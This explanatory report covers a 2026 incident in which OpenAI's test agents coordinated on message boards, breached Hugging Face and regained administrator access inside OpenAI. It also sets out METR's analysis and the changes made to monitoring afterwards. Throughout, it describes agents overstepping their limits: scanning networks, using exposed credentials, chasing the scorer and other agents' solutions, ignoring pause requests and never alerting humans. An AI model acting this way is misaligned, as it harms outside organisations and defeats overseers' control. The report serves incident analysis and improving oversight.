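METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, so the earlier account was incomplete but had some basis. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their flags.

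### What the supervisors saw

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage don't learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
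| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings down the package service | OpenAI fixes known weaknesses and rebuilds the service, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up new message boards | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
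| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | It informs Hugging Face and discloses its role on the 21st |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after agents first obtained data from its servers. More than eight days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause, and that alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Agents gained control of more of those systems between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests.

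The two companies made the connection almost by chance, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Why an outsider reported it first

OpenAI had warning signs, and its on-call staff even identified the message board on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later didn't know about the board or what it implied. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. The agents still tended to look for each other, and within about a day of the restart they were communicating again.

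Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its software used a language model to sort security signals, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face had an easier judgement to make than OpenAI, because nobody had permission to do what the agents were doing on its systems. At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to be hacking something, so staff may have found it easier to explain a network scan as part of the test.

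OpenAI also wasn't routinely checking these agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It had software for this but had used it mainly on agents that wrote code inside the company. People could not have monitored the agents by reading their messages. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or nearly 400 an hour, so one person spending ten seconds on each would have fallen behind.

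But a monitor could have found good reason to stop the run by reading a single transcript. Many agents wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the agents alerted a person, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead. A channel for reporting problems and impossible tasks would be easy to add, although agents determined to pass might not use it.

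### Was the attack emergent?

The breach itself isn't clearly emergent, because an agent working alone might do something similar. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file. OpenAI's account doesn't mention help from other agents.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would attack an outside company when working alone. Among 20,000 isolated agents, an average of two would attack, and the chance of at least one attack would be about 86%. With these invented figures, a breach would not be surprising even if the agents never communicated, but it would be extremely unlikely for 700 of them to take part.

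The spread of participation in the attack is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server and another reproduced the result.

Each agent may have read the announcement and decided for itself that the discovery was useful, although the pattern looks like contagion. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and many had the same kind of problem. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR classified, only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The count of 533 also excludes the many thousands of agents that never found the board.

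Four test runs using a simulated company could distinguish between these explanations. Every run would need the same model, tasks and time limits, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had harder tasks or more time to reason.

| Run | What a rise in participation over the previous run would indicate |
|---|---|
| Agents work alone | (This run provides the baseline) |
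| Agents work alone, but each receives the discovery | The information is enough to make an agent join |
| Each agent also reads a recorded message board, where nobody replies | Other agents' example or requests have an effect |
| Agents use a live message board | Replies and assignments have an effect |

If 90% joined in the second run, their willingness to attack would be a property of single agents that earlier tests had missed, much like the naming bias that appears only after a mismatch. If participation stayed low until the fourth run, there would be a strong case for calling that willingness emergent. An experimenter could also change the recorded board to show 5, 50 or 500 participants. If agents were joining because others had, more of them should join when the board showed more participants.

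Some anecdotes suggest that agents changed each other's decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

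### How well the agents divided the work

Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, and a few coordinated the rest. Before the attack, one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

The agents often coordinated poorly. They duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's files. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, but nobody answered in time. This is level 6 on the ten-point scale, with other agents in the operator's place.

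Division of labour is a group property almost by definition, but METR thinks it also let the group do things that a single agent could not. METR's best example is an experiment on the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it can't learn how the scorer handled the submission. Some agents arranged for information to reach the others after they themselves had submitted, at some risk to their scores. A lone agent could not have benefited from this, however long it ran.

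METR says it is hard to tell how much coordination contributed to the group's other achievements without further experiments. A fair comparison would give one agent, or several isolated agents, the same total computing budget as the group. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and warns that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

Early on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents stopped running for unknown reasons, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but the drop doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered, because so many other agents stopped at the same time. An exact repeat is also unlikely, because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and closed it even to its own researchers.

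### Changes to monitoring and the authority to stop a run

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every model that can use tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most severe alerts go at any hour to someone on call, who may end the experiment.

If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responded. Under the new rules, a run should stop unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. In June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. The rules allow an hour between detection and pause, compared with the five and a half hours it took on 19 July.

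OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so detecting this incident doesn't show how well they would detect an unfamiliar one.

False alarms could also undermine the new rules. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have 20 false alarms to investigate, which would take ten hours at half an hour each. Like Anthropic's testers, responders might tire and start dismissing alerts out of habit.

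OpenAI has also tightened isolation by removing the package service from the research environment involved, restricting internet access, and putting two independent layers of network controls around high-risk tests. Isolation matters for stopping a group of agents because ending their runs doesn't erase what they have left for others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier attack in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

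Staff who receive an alert also need clear authority to act on it. OpenAI is writing rules on who may pause a test or isolate a system, and it plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents one trigger for escalation. Such a trigger might have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff had found the message board but saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

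Hugging Face closed the routes the attackers had used and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It also advises other companies to have a capable AI model ready on their own computers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in monitoring and governance. IANS's experts added that OpenAI's report left open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

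METR could not judge the remedies because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned changes. It also excluded the events in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. For this incident, the evidence that the countermeasures would do so comes mainly from OpenAI.
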